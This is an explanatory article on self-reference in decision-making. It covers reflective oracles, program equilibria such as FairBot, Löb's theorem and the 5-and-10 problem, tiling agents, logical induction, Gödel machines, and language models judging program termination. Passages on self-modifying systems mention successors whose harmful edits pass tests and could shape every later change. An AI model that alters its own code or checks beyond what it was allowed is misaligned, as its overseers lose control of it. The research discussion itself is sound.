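In their example, two people play matching pennies once a day for treats. If both show heads, B buys A an ice cream, and if both show tails, a milkshake. If A shows heads and B shows tails, A buys B a Coke, and if A shows tails and B shows heads, A buys B a bag of chips. Neither knows how much the other likes each treat. Suppose for simplicity that both care only about today.

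If both players choose a side for certain, their forecasts can't both be nearly right, for the same reason that MATCH and DIFFER can't both succeed. So for both to forecast well, at least one must intend to randomise. A perfectly rational player randomises only if she expects exactly the same benefit from either side. Suppose B thinks that A will play heads with probability 0.127. B must then like these two gambles equally:

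- a 12.7 per cent chance of buying the ice cream and an 87.3 per cent chance of eating the chips
- a 12.7 per cent chance of drinking the Coke and an 87.3 per cent chance of buying the milkshake

Nothing guarantees that B's tastes balance this exactly. On any day there are only finitely many possible histories of heads and tails, so B's method could have produced only finitely many forecasts. If her tastes are drawn from a continuous distribution, the probability that they fit any of these forecasts exactly is zero. Both players therefore choose one side with certainty, and at least one of them forecasts badly.

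Foster and Young extend this to players who care about the future. Their theorem covers two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium gives each move some probability. Each payoff includes a random amount, drawn from a continuous distribution before play begins, and each player learns only their own payoffs. The players maximise their expected payoffs exactly and forecast each other only from the moves they observe. If the random amounts are small enough, then with probability one at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play does not come close to a Nash equilibrium. A player fails to learn if the average squared error of their forecasts does not shrink to zero, which means that bad forecasts continue for a positive fraction of the time.

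The failure depends on the players maximising exactly. If the random additions range over a width λ and both players toss fair coins, either could gain at most λ/2 per round by choosing the better side instead. Players willing to forgo this tiny gain can toss fair coins forever, and each can correctly forecast a 50 per cent chance of heads.

An outside observer may also find regularities that the players miss. In a learning rule called fictitious play, each player assumes that the other will keep choosing heads as often as in the past, and plays the best reply to that frequency. In matching pennies, the long-run frequencies of heads and tails approach those of the equilibrium, even if neither player ever randomises. The observer can predict these averages while both players keep misjudging the next move.

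### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein and colleagues found a way for two such players to reason perfectly about each other, using a different imaginary device called a reflective oracle. It answers questions of the form "is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than p?", where the program may itself consult the same oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

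The oracle may answer randomly when the probability exactly equals the threshold in the query, and this exception avoids the diagonal argument. For example, a program could query the oracle about whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than a half, and then do the opposite. A definite yes would be wrong because the program would then output 0, and a definite no would be wrong because it would output 1. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly a half, so the random answer is allowed.

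In matching pennies, the players no longer need to simulate each other:

```
MATCH:
    if ORACLE(DIFFER plays heads, 1/2) = yes:
        play heads
    else:
        play tails

DIFFER:
    if ORACLE(MATCH plays heads, 1/2) = yes:
        play tails
    else:
        play heads
```

Let m be the probability that MATCH plays heads, and d the probability that DIFFER does. If d were greater than 1/2, the oracle would answer yes to MATCH, which would always play heads. The oracle would then answer yes to DIFFER, which would always play tails, making d zero. If d were less than 1/2, MATCH would always play tails and DIFFER would always play heads, making d one. Both cases are contradictions, so d must be 1/2. Then m must also be 1/2, because any other value would make DIFFER's move certain. The oracle therefore has to answer both questions at random, and each program plays heads with probability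 1/2, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

Each program can find out the exact probability that the other will play heads, but not which side it will play. Asking the oracle again doesn't help, because every call gets a new random answer. Each program calls the oracle only once, so it always finishes.

The same construction works for games with any finite number of players and moves. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the players' choices form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle's answers to the relevant questions meet the conditions for a reflective oracle. Such an oracle exists by a fixed-point argument related to the one for published forecasts.

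Every equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle, so a shared oracle also settles which equilibrium the players reach. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each wants to keep left if the other does, and right if the other does. With one oracle both will keep left, and with another both will keep right, but drivers who consulted different oracles could crash. The construction gives up certainty about individual moves and requires the players to share an oracle that no program can fully reproduce.

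### A class that contains its own best replies

Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to address the grain-of-truth problem. They defined a class of strategies containing every strategy that a program with access to a fixed reflective oracle can carry out. The class includes all ordinary computable strategies, as well as best replies to beliefs about the class itself. Programs can compute these best replies because the oracle can compare the expected values of two moves and randomise if they tie.

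They also proved that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. This means that a program can produce a series of guesses that approaches the right value for each answer, although there is generally no way to tell how close the current guess is. Halting is also limit-computable. A program can guess "no" while another program runs, and change its guess to "yes" if that program stops. The guess is eventually right in every case, but a "no" may later prove wrong.

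Leike and colleagues' program approximates a reflective oracle in stages. At each stage, it covers more questions, runs the programs in them for longer, and gives the answers more precisely. It discards any set of answers that the runs have contradicted. A set that passes a thousand stages may fail at the next one, so the program sometimes has to go back and try another.

Some reflective oracles do not let a program solve the halting problem. If they all did, a program with access to a limit-computable reflective oracle could calculate the oracle's answer about the program itself, instead of asking for it. The program could then determine whether the answer was yes, no or random, and choose a definite output that contradicted it. Randomising prevents such contradictions only if programs cannot calculate the oracle's answers in this way.

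Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) write in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that the 2016 paper did not fully formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. The 2016 paper concentrated on unknown games and on players who use Thompson sampling. Such a player picks one hypothesis at random according to her current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. She therefore explores more than a player who always chooses the best reply to her beliefs as a whole, since that player may avoid a risky move forever and never learn what it does.

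Wyeth and colleagues supply the missing proof for players who always choose best replies in a known, repeated game. If each player starts with a belief that covers the whole class, their play eventually comes close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium. For unknown games, they show that players using Thompson sampling become increasingly likely to play nearly best replies. These players don't need to know at the start that they have opponents, because each treats the others as part of the environment it is learning about.

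This does not contradict Nachbar's theorem, because the class is not neutral. It contains a randomising strategy that works through a list of all programs and, on day t, uses the oracle to do the opposite of what program t would do. Every deterministic strategy in the class is carried out by some program on the list, so on that program's day it makes a move that the randomising strategy has no chance of making. The class therefore fails Nachbar's condition on randomising strategies.

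Foster and Young's theorem does not apply either, because its payoffs come from a continuous range that includes numbers no program can compute, while payoffs in the new construction must be computable, at least with the oracle's help. Wyeth and colleagues add that some programs never produce a move, and the oracle determines how the players' beliefs account for these programs. This leaves the oracle enough freedom to make the values of heads and tails exactly equal when the players need to randomise.

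The construction also applies to an agent that is unsure of its own future behaviour. Hutter and other researchers proposed such an agent, Self-AIXI, in 2023. It is a variant of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers a vast range of computable environments and plans the best course of action. Self-AIXI predicts its own later moves instead of planning them. It makes these predictions from a model of itself, as it would for another agent, and chooses the current move with the best expected result given those predictions. The original proposal assumed that Self-AIXI was one of the agents its self-model could describe, but did not construct a class of agents for which this was true. Wyeth and colleagues show that it is true for the class built from a reflective oracle. They do not prove that Self-AIXI always comes to act as well as AIXI, because that argument relies on a further technical condition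 that nobody has shown to hold.

Limit-computability makes these agents easier to approximate, but they still aren't ordinary programs that give a correct answer and stop. Wyeth and colleagues also say it is hard to justify assuming that all the players use the same reflective oracle. The assumption makes more sense for one agent reasoning about itself, and they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture.

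### Simulation that stops at random

Two programs can also avoid the endless regress without an oracle. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program for the prisoner's dilemma that sometimes cooperates without looking at its opponent:

```
FAIR(opponent):
    with probability 0.05:
        cooperate
    otherwise:
        run opponent against FAIR and copy its move
```

When two copies of FAIR meet, each may simulate the other, which may simulate the first, and so on, but each level has a 5 per cent chance of ending the chain. The average number of levels, counting the original program, is 1/0.05 = 20. About 0.6 per cent of chains go beyond 100 levels, and the probability that a chain never ends is zero. The last program in the chain cooperates and each program above it copies the one below, so both players always cooperate.

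In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Oesterheld (2022) states that two copies of FAIR form a Nash equilibrium. Suppose, for example, that each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and that a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets nothing. Against a program that always defects, FAIR cooperates only 5 per cent of the time, so the program's average payoff is 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2, whereas it would have got 3 by cooperating. Oesterheld also shows that FAIR can cooperate with programs that cooperate only after proving that their opponent will.

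The average running time can be infinite even when the average number of levels is only 20. This happens if each program interprets the next one line by line and each layer makes everything below it three times slower, because long chains then take so much time. Programs can avoid this by having the computer run the opponent's code directly.

Random stopping makes the simulations end, but it doesn't always make them good predictions. Suppose that MATCH and DIFFER each play heads outright with probability 0.05 and otherwise simulate the other and respond as before. The probabilities of heads then satisfy

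m = 0.05 + 0.95d and d = 0.05 + 0.95(1 − m),

which gives m ≈ 0.526 and d ≈ 0.501. Both programs finish, but each simulated opponent draws different random numbers from the real one, so its move matches the real move only about half the time. Two copies of FAIR avoid this problem because every chain leads to cooperation, whichever random numbers they draw.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains that the method also works poorly with more than two players. With three players, a program that doesn't stop has to simulate both of the others. Each simulation leads to an average of 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 more, so there are about 600 on average ten levels down. Making each program stop more than half the time would bring the average number of new simulations below one. But FAIR would then cooperate outright so often that, with the payoffs above, a single opponent who always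 defected would earn more than 3 and no longer have a reason to cooperate.

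## Proving in advance what you will do

An agent can also reason about itself by formal proof, which can establish what a program will do without running it. For example, a few lines of logic show that the program counting to a billion will print No. An agent that searches for proofs about its own actions might therefore avoid both the delay and the endless regress of simulation.

Suppose such an agent has access to its own source code and accepts whatever a formal system F proves, where F is Peano arithmetic or something stronger. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have done much of the work on these agents, and most of their results depend on Löb's theorem.

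### Löb's theorem

People who rely on a proof system believe that what it proves is true. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that F can prove this about itself, in the form "if F proves S, then S", only for sentences S that it already proves. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture. If F proved "if F proves the Riemann hypothesis, then the hypothesis is true", F would also prove the Riemann hypothesis, even if the hypothesis is false.

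The proof uses a sentence L, built by Gödel's method so that F proves L equivalent to "if F proves L, then S". Assume that F proves "if F proves S, then S". F can then carry out the first four of these steps:

1. Suppose that F proves L. Then F also proves the equivalent sentence, "if F proves L, then S".
2. F also proves that it proves L, because it can check any proof it has.
3. From these two results, F proves S.
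4. By the assumption, S is then true. So if F proves L, then S.
5. The conclusion of step 4 is equivalent to L, so F has now proved L.
6. F can therefore prove that it proves L, and with step 4 this gives S.

Gödel's second theorem follows when S is "0 = 1", because a system that proves its own consistency also proves "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1".

Löb's theorem requires a proof of the conditional in F, not just its truth. *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* sets a puzzle that depends on this difference, in which a faulty argument leads from "I cannot prove that 2 = 1" to "2 = 1". If F is consistent, it doesn't prove that 2 = 1, so "if F proves that 2 = 1, then 2 = 1" is true, because "if P, then Q" counts as true whenever P is false. But a consistent F cannot prove this conditional, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

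### Choosing between 5 and 10 dollars

The convention that an if-then statement is true whenever its condition is false causes trouble for an agent that chooses by proof. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe an agent that can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. The agent has its own source code and that of its world, which pays the agent the value of the bill it takes.

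```
AGENT:
    search for a proof of a sentence of the form
        "if AGENT takes 5, it gets x, and
         if AGENT takes 10, it gets y"
        with x greater than y
    if the search finds one:
        take 5
    else:
        take 10
```

If the agent searches for long enough, it takes the five dollars, even though one would expect the search to fail because ten is more than five.

To see why, let S be the sentence "if AGENT takes 5, it gets 5, and if AGENT takes 10, it gets 0". Suppose S is provable. Then the search succeeds and the agent takes 5 and gets 5, so the first half of S is true. The second half is also true, because the agent does not take 10. So if S is provable, it is true. F can prove this implication from the two source codes. By Löb's theorem, F therefore proves S, so the agent finds a proof and takes the five dollars.

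The sentence the agent proved, "if I take 10, I get 0", is true, but only because the agent doesn't take 10. The agent's mistake is to treat it as information about what taking 10 would bring. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious counterfactual. More thinking time doesn't correct the mistake, and the agent makes it only if it searches long enough to find the proof.

They acknowledge that the example is slightly contrived, because the agent takes 5 when it finds a proof and 10 when it doesn't. Another agent could look for any proof about what both actions yield, shortest first, and take the better action. It would take the ten dollars here, since "if I take 10, I get 10" has a very short proof. But Vladimir Slepnev shows in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* that searching in this order offers little protection against spurious proofs. (UDT is updateless decision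 theory, which recommends whatever an agent's earlier self would have committed to.) If the world does a long calculation before paying out the ten dollars, the genuine proof gets longer because it must include the steps of that calculation, while the spurious proof can leave them out and stays about the same length.

In Slepnev's main example, a separate program gives the agent a proof, and the agent checks that it is valid before acting on it. The program looks for a proof that action 1 yields 5 and every other action yields at most 5. It finds one, by the same argument from Löb's theorem, even though the other action would have yielded 10. Checking proofs therefore does not protect an agent from whoever chooses which valid proofs it sees.

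Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, points out that the problem arises from comparing actions. An agent could instead take an action only if it proves that the action earns at least $7. If it proved this about taking the $5 bill, it would take that bill and get only $5, so a system that proves only truths contains no such proof. The drawback is that somebody has to choose the threshold. With a threshold of $3, the agent might take either bill. The problem also returns if the agent has a fallback action and switches only to an action it can prove is better. If the fallback is to take the $10 bill, the agent may prove that doing so yields $1 and take the $5 bill instead.

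### Acting against one's own proofs

Vladimir Nesov proposed a fix that lets the agent keep comparing actions. Before doing anything else, the agent looks for a proof that it will *not* take some action, and if it finds one, takes that action immediately. With two options, a proof that it will take 5 is also a proof that it won't take 10, so the agent would respond by taking 10. People who work on the problem call this "playing chicken with the universe".

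Suppose the agent checks every proof up to some length and finds a proof that it will not take 10. It then takes 10. Setting out the agent's finite run step by step gives a proof in F that it takes 10, so F would prove both that the agent takes 10 and that it does not. If F is consistent, there is no such proof within the limit. The agent therefore cannot prove its choice before it acts. A longer proof may exist, and writing out the whole run gives one.

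The rule also removes the spurious counterfactual. F proves from the world's source code that taking 10 yields 10. If F also proved that taking 10 yields 0, it could prove that the agent doesn't take 10, since the agent can't receive both amounts. The rule would then make the agent take 10, and F would again be inconsistent. So, as long as the first search is long enough to cover that extra step, the agent finds only the genuine payoffs and takes the ten dollars.

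Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* removes the limit on proof length by letting the agent ask an oracle whether a proof of any length exists. The argument then requires F to be sound, meaning that it proves only truths, which is a stronger condition than consistency. Slepnev tests the agent on Newcomb's problem. One box contains a thousand dollars, and a predictor has put a million in another only if it predicted that the agent would leave the thousand behind. The agent leaves the thousand and gets the million. People can prove this by assuming that F is sound, but F cannot prove it.

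An agent with this rule is counterpredictive towards its own proofs, much as the box with two lights is towards predictions that others give it. Unlike the box, the agent ensures that it never has a prediction to defeat.

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, considers an agent without the rule. For each action, the agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order, asks an oracle whether F proves that the action yields that payoff, and records the first payoff for which the answer is yes. Suppose the first payoff it checks is 0 for taking 10 and 5 for taking 5. If F proved that the agent doesn't take 10, F would also prove "if the agent takes 10, it gets 0". The agent would then record 0 for taking 10 and 5 for taking 5, so it would take 5. By Löb's theorem, F therefore proves that the agent doesn't take 10. The argument works only because F can prove that the agent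 would reach the spurious payoff before the genuine one.

If the agent asks about the highest possible payoff first for every action, a proof that it won't take an action makes that action look as attractive as possible. This has the same effect as playing chicken. Benson-Tilsen proves that, for agents of this kind, this order of questions is the only one that guarantees the best choice whatever the actual payoffs are.

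He still finds the solution unsatisfactory, because the agent deliberately keeps itself ignorant of its own choice. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. The rule is also hard to extend to agents that reason with probabilities, because in one framework an agent that takes any action with probability zero may only raise that probability to an infinitesimal.

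### Trusting a successor that uses the same proofs

Löb's theorem also poses a problem for an agent that wants to build a better version of itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. An agent "tiles" if it approves successors much like itself, which approve similar successors in turn. Their agent follows the rule that Fallenstein discusses, taking an action only if F proves that the action achieves its goal.

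Suppose the agent considers building a faster successor with the same goal, system F and rule. It knows that the successor will take an action b only if F proves "if b, then the goal is achieved". To approve the successor, the agent must prove, for every action b the successor might take, that if F proves this sentence about b, the sentence is true. By Löb's theorem, F can prove this only for sentences about b that it already proves. The agent can therefore approve in advance only actions it could have justified itself. It wants the successor to find plans it has not thought of, but it can't give general approval to those. LessWrong's *tiling agents* calls this the Löbian obstacle.

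If F is sound, every action the successor takes will achieve the goal, but the agent cannot prove this using F alone. The obstacle therefore does not mean that the successor is untrustworthy.

One solution is to give the agent a stronger system than its successor. Let F+1 be F with added axioms that whatever F proves is true. An agent that uses F+1 can approve any successor that uses F. But it can't approve one that uses F+1, so each generation must have a weaker system than the last. An agent that starts with ten such layers of axioms can approve ten generations of successors, and the last uses plain F.

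Alternatively, the agent could require only that its successor take no action without a proof in F and impose the same requirement on its own successors. The agent can verify this by inspecting the successor's code, without proving that F is sound. However, the requirement covers only the successor's proofs, not the effects of its actions, and it prevents later generations from adopting a better proof system.

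Unlimited trust would cause a different problem, which Yudkowsky calls the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent wants somebody to press a button someday, and it can prove that tomorrow's successor will act only in ways that achieve this goal. It can then justify leaving the button alone today. Its successor can justify the same decision tomorrow, as can every later successor, and nobody ever presses the button.

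The obstacle may matter less to agents that reason with probabilities. Löb's theorem concerns what F *proves*, so it does not apply to an agent that is only 99 per cent sure that F's proofs are reliable. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit this observation to Stuart Armstrong, who did not show that such agents would approve similar successors. Their paper sketches basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of an action's possible outcomes. However, such an agent no longer has a proof that its successors will succeed.

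### Programs that cooperate by proof

The reasoning that makes an agent take five dollars can also help two programs to cooperate. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study programs that read each other's source code before playing the game once. One of them, FairBot, cooperates only on proof:

```
FAIRBOT(opponent):
    if F proves that opponent cooperates with FAIRBOT:
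        cooperate
    else:
        defect
```

Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, as Slepnev first showed, although it looks as though each will wait for the other and both will defect. Let A be the sentence "the first program cooperates" and B the sentence "the second program cooperates". F proves from the source code that if A is provable then B is true, and that if B is provable then A is true. A proof of "A and B" gives a proof of each half, so F also proves that if "A and B" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, F then proves "A and B" itself. Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

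Mutual defection would have been just as consistent. The outcome depends on which action requires a proof. If two programs instead defect when they can prove that the other defects, and otherwise cooperate, the same argument with the two actions exchanged shows that both defect. As with the rumour about the bank, more than one prediction could have come true, but here the programs' rule determines which one does.

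If F is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses this to show that two FairBots form a Nash equilibrium, since a player who switches to a program that defects against FairBot gets mutual defection instead of mutual cooperation.

Economists and computer scientists had already found programs that cooperate in this game, but only with exact copies of themselves, so an extra comment in the other program's code was enough to make them defect. FairBots can cooperate even if they use different programming languages or proof systems. Barasz and colleagues describe a pair that cooperate although one assumes that Peano arithmetic is consistent and the other assumes that it isn't.

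FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could safely defect. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault. They compare FairBot to someone with a cold who goes out to infect his friends to repay the virus for not making him sicker. They therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but not with a program that always cooperates.

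PrudentBot needs a slightly stronger system for the proof about defection. FairBot defects against the program that always defects because it finds no proof that this program cooperates. To be sure that no such proof exists, PrudentBot must assume that FairBot's system, Peano arithmetic, is consistent. Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second theorem, so PrudentBot adds that consistency as an axiom for the proof of defection. It uses Peano arithmetic alone for the proof of cooperation.

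No program does best against every opponent, because some opponent could cooperate with all programs except that one. Barasz and colleagues also say their results do not show that intelligent agents will cooperate in practice. Real agents seldom exchange reliable source code, and the proof searches might take impossibly long.

Critch dropped the assumption of unlimited search in a 2019 paper in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*. His FairBot checks only proofs of at most k characters and defects if none of them shows that its opponent will cooperate. He asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two such programs would do against each other, and none of them at first gave a correct answer with a valid argument. Most expected both programs to search up to the limit and defect.

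His theorem concerns a statement p(k) that depends on a number k. Suppose F proves, for every k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. Then, if f grows fast enough, F proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. With an efficient way of encoding proofs, f need only grow faster than the logarithm of k, which is roughly the number of digits in k. FairBot's limit on proof length is k, which grows much faster than that, so two FairBots with a large enough limit cooperate. The result extends to any two programs that each cooperate whenever they find a short enough proof that the other will, provided the length limit allows for the length of the other's code.

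Critch proves that a threshold exists but does not calculate it. Exhaustive search is hopeless even with a modest limit on proof length, because an alphabet of 50 characters gives about 10¹⁷⁰ texts of 100 characters. Oesterheld's FAIR avoids the search by simulating its opponent and stopping at random, but it sometimes cooperates with a program that defects, which a FairBot with a sound proof system never does.

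### Probabilities that improve over time

An agent that reasons only by proof can't judge whether a sentence is true until it proves or refutes it. People often form reasonable opinions sooner, for instance that a digit of π they haven't computed has a one-half probability of being even. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, gives an algorithm that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revises these probabilities day by day, while a separate program gradually proves theorems.

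*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) interprets the probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents corresponds to a probability of 50 per cent. The algorithm is a *logical inductor* if, roughly, no trader who uses an efficient strategy and risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits.

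This requirement makes the prices follow patterns before proofs are available. If every sentence in some easily described series turns out to be true but the prices stay at 50 cents, a trader can keep buying at that price and collecting a dollar each time. The prices must therefore rise, often long before the theorem-proving program proves the sentences.

Some sentences are never proved or refuted, so shares in them never pay out. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that the market instead values a trader's shares under every assignment of true and false to sentences that is still logically possible, given what the program has proved. A share in a sentence plus a share in its negation is worth a dollar under every such assignment, so their prices must add up to a dollar in the long run.

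The market can also handle sentences about its own prices. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its price on day n is below 80 cents. As with CONTRARY, any confident forecast is wrong, because a price near 100 cents makes the sentence false and a price near zero makes it true.

Suppose the market prices a new sentence of this kind each day, always at 50 cents. Every sentence is then true, and a trader who buys a share each day makes 50 cents each time. If the price is always 90 cents, every sentence is false, and a trader who sells a share each day makes 90 cents each time. The price must therefore approach 80 cents over time. Near that level, tiny price movements decide whether each sentence is true. If about 80 per cent of the sentences are true, regular buying and regular selling both break even.

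A trader who could buy whenever the price was just below 80 cents, and sell whenever it was just above, would still win every time. The definition excludes such traders by requiring that orders change gradually as the price changes, so nobody can switch abruptly at 80 cents. Because orders change gradually, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem also guarantees that suitable prices exist, as it does for published election forecasts. In a reflective oracle, a random answer at the threshold serves a similar purpose.

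The uncertainty is brief, because once the market has set the price for day n, anyone can look it up and see whether that day's sentence is true, and later prices can reflect this. When a question depends on its own answer, a logical inductor therefore gives a probability that nobody can exploit, rather than deciding the question in advance. Its guarantees concern the long run and do not establish how soon its probabilities become accurate.

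Using probabilities doesn't by itself solve the choice between 5 and 10 dollars. An agent that is certain it will take 5 gives taking 10 a probability of zero. Calculating the probability of a payoff if it takes 10 then means dividing zero by zero, which is undefined. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* explains that a trader in a logical inductor can bet that an action would turn out badly. If the agent avoids the action because of the bet, nothing ever shows the bet to be wrong, so the trader loses no money and can repeat it.

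Adding a little uncertainty does not help much either. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that nearly always takes the path on the left, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to end badly, because it would then be malfunctioning. That expectation may be its only reason for going left, even if the path on the right is better.

A more effective solution is for the agent to try each action occasionally, at times it can't predict. This corresponds to playing chicken, and lets the agent learn from experience what each action yields. However, an unpredictable action can have different results from the same action taken as a matter of policy. In another of their examples, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. An agent whose code makes a practice of theft won't get the job, but a rare, random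 theft might go unpunished. If the agent learns only from its random thefts, it will conclude that stealing is profitable.

### Gödel machines

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. As described in *Gödel Machines*, it starts with axioms about its hardware, its initial code, its environment and the goal it should maximise. According to a later overview, *2006* (2007), part of the program generates pairs of proofs and pieces of code. When it finds a proof that using the code to rewrite the machine would increase expected success at the goal, it makes the change.

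The machine may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs. Schmidhuber argues that each change is the best available overall, because the machine must first prove that making it now is better than continuing to search for alternatives. This guarantee depends on the axioms being true, and the machine will never make a useful change if the required proof doesn't exist or is too long to find. If a rewrite installs a new proof searcher with the same axioms, the machine must also justify relying on proofs that the new searcher will find later, and this requirement leads to the Löbian obstacle.

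The *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) drops the requirement of proof. It keeps an archive of programs that write software, each built around a language model. In each round, it selects some of them to produce modified versions of their own code, tests the new versions, and discards those that don't work. It can keep a version that isn't the best so far, because a later improvement may start from it.

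Testing a new version requires no axioms about the environment and avoids the Löbian obstacle, because the system never has to prove that the new version is trustworthy. But a test covers only the cases tried. A new version that solves a hundred test problems may fail on the next one or be worse than the old version at something nobody tested.

A good score also doesn't show that a program will be good at producing further improvements. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that a successor system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, addresses this by judging a program partly by how well its descendants perform. This is closer to Schmidhuber's original aim of considering how a change affects all later changes, although the system estimates those effects from experience.

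In the Darwin Gödel Machine, programs cannot alter the procedures for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. This gives them more ways to improve, but a harmful edit that passes the tests can affect how the system makes every later change.

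## Deciding whether real programs halt

The Darwin Gödel Machine tests its new versions instead of proving that they are better, because such proofs are usually too hard to find. Proofs that a program halts are often easier, and software tools called termination checkers find many of them automatically. The halting theorem implies that no termination checker can give a correct yes or no about every program, so designers let their checkers answer "unknown".

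### How a termination checker works

In this loop, a and b start as whole numbers:

```
while a > 0 and b > 0:
    if a > b:
        a = a - b
    else:
        b = b - a
```

If they start at 15 and 6, they become 9 and 6, then 3 and 6, then 3 and 3, and finally 3 and 0, where the loop ends. Their sum falls on every pass, from 21 to 15, 9, 6 and 3, although neither number does. The sum falls for any starting values that enter the loop, because each pass subtracts a positive number from one of the two. A whole number can't fall forever and stay positive, so the loop always ends.

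Computer scientists call a quantity like this sum a ranking function. Turing described the method in 1949. A checker must find a candidate and then verify it. To verify a + b, it uses a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying logical and arithmetical constraints, to look for values for which the loop runs but the sum is already negative or doesn't fall. If the solver proves there are none, the loop terminates from every starting point. Running the loop from every pair of 32-bit numbers instead would take more than 500 years at a billion pairs a second.

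Finding a candidate is the hard part. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, give this example:

```
while x > 0:
    x = x - y
    y = y + 1
```

Starting from x = 5 and y = −2, x takes the values 5, 7, 8, 8, 7, 5, 2 and −2. It rises at first because y is negative, so subtracting y increases x. Li and colleagues prove that no expression of the form ax + by + c works as a ranking function here. A checker that tries only such expressions returns "unknown", although the loop always ends if we ignore the computer's limit on the size of numbers. A checker that allows a two-phase argument will succeed, because −y falls until y is positive, and x falls from then on.

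Every deterministic program that terminates has a ranking function, because the number of loop passes it has left is one. But a method that always found a ranking function and proved that it worked would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So however many kinds of argument a checker uses, some terminating programs will need another kind.

The checker needs different evidence to show that a program can run for ever. A loop that adds 2 to x while x is even never stops if x starts even, because adding 2 keeps it even. The checker can report this as a witness, which consists of a path into the loop and back to its start, and the condition that makes the path repeat. If it finds neither a ranking function nor a witness in the time allowed, it returns "unknown".

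### Language models in the verification competition

In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) gave five language models the 2,328 C programs from the Termination category of the 2025 International Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP). About 66 per cent of the programs terminate on every input. The models had to classify each program as always terminating, able to run for ever, or "unknown". If a model classified a program as able to run for ever, it also had to supply a witness, which a separate program, UAutomizer, checked.

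The scoring penalises mistakes heavily. A correct "terminates" earns 2 points. A correct "can run for ever" earns 1 point if the witness passes and nothing if it fails, and "unknown" also earns nothing. A wrong "can run for ever" loses 16 points, and a wrong "terminates" loses 32. Answering "terminates" is therefore worthwhile only if the probability that it is correct is at least about 94 per cent (32/34).

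Sultan and colleagues scored each model first on a single answer per program, then on the consensus of ten answers. For the consensus, they ignored any "unknown" answers and used the verdict if the rest agreed, or recorded "unknown" if the rest conflicted. The table compares the average scores with those of the three leading tools from the competition. The highest possible score was 4,079.

| | Single answer | Ten answers must agree |
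|---|---|---|
| PROTON (tool) | 3,685 | |
| UAutomizer (tool) | 3,334 | |
| AProVE (tool) | 2,219 | |
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 |
| CWM | 1,491 | 3,129 |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 |

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have come second and third, just behind PROTON, with ten answers per program, but both score below UAutomizer with only one. Ten answers help because a verdict can be withheld when they disagree, and under these rules "unknown" scores better than a wrong verdict. On F1, a measure of accuracy that here counts "unknown" as a mistake, requiring agreement lowered Claude's score for non-terminating programs from 0.96 to 0.89.

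The models were much worse at supplying evidence. When GPT-5 correctly classified a program as able to run for ever, its witness passed the check only 41.4 per cent of the time, and Claude's passed 40.7 per cent. Most of the rejected witnesses had the right format but didn't describe a valid infinite run. The actual competition accepts a witness that passes any of several checkers, so the models might have done somewhat better there. But the rules don't require proof that a program terminates, so for about two-thirds of the programs the models only had to get the verdict right.

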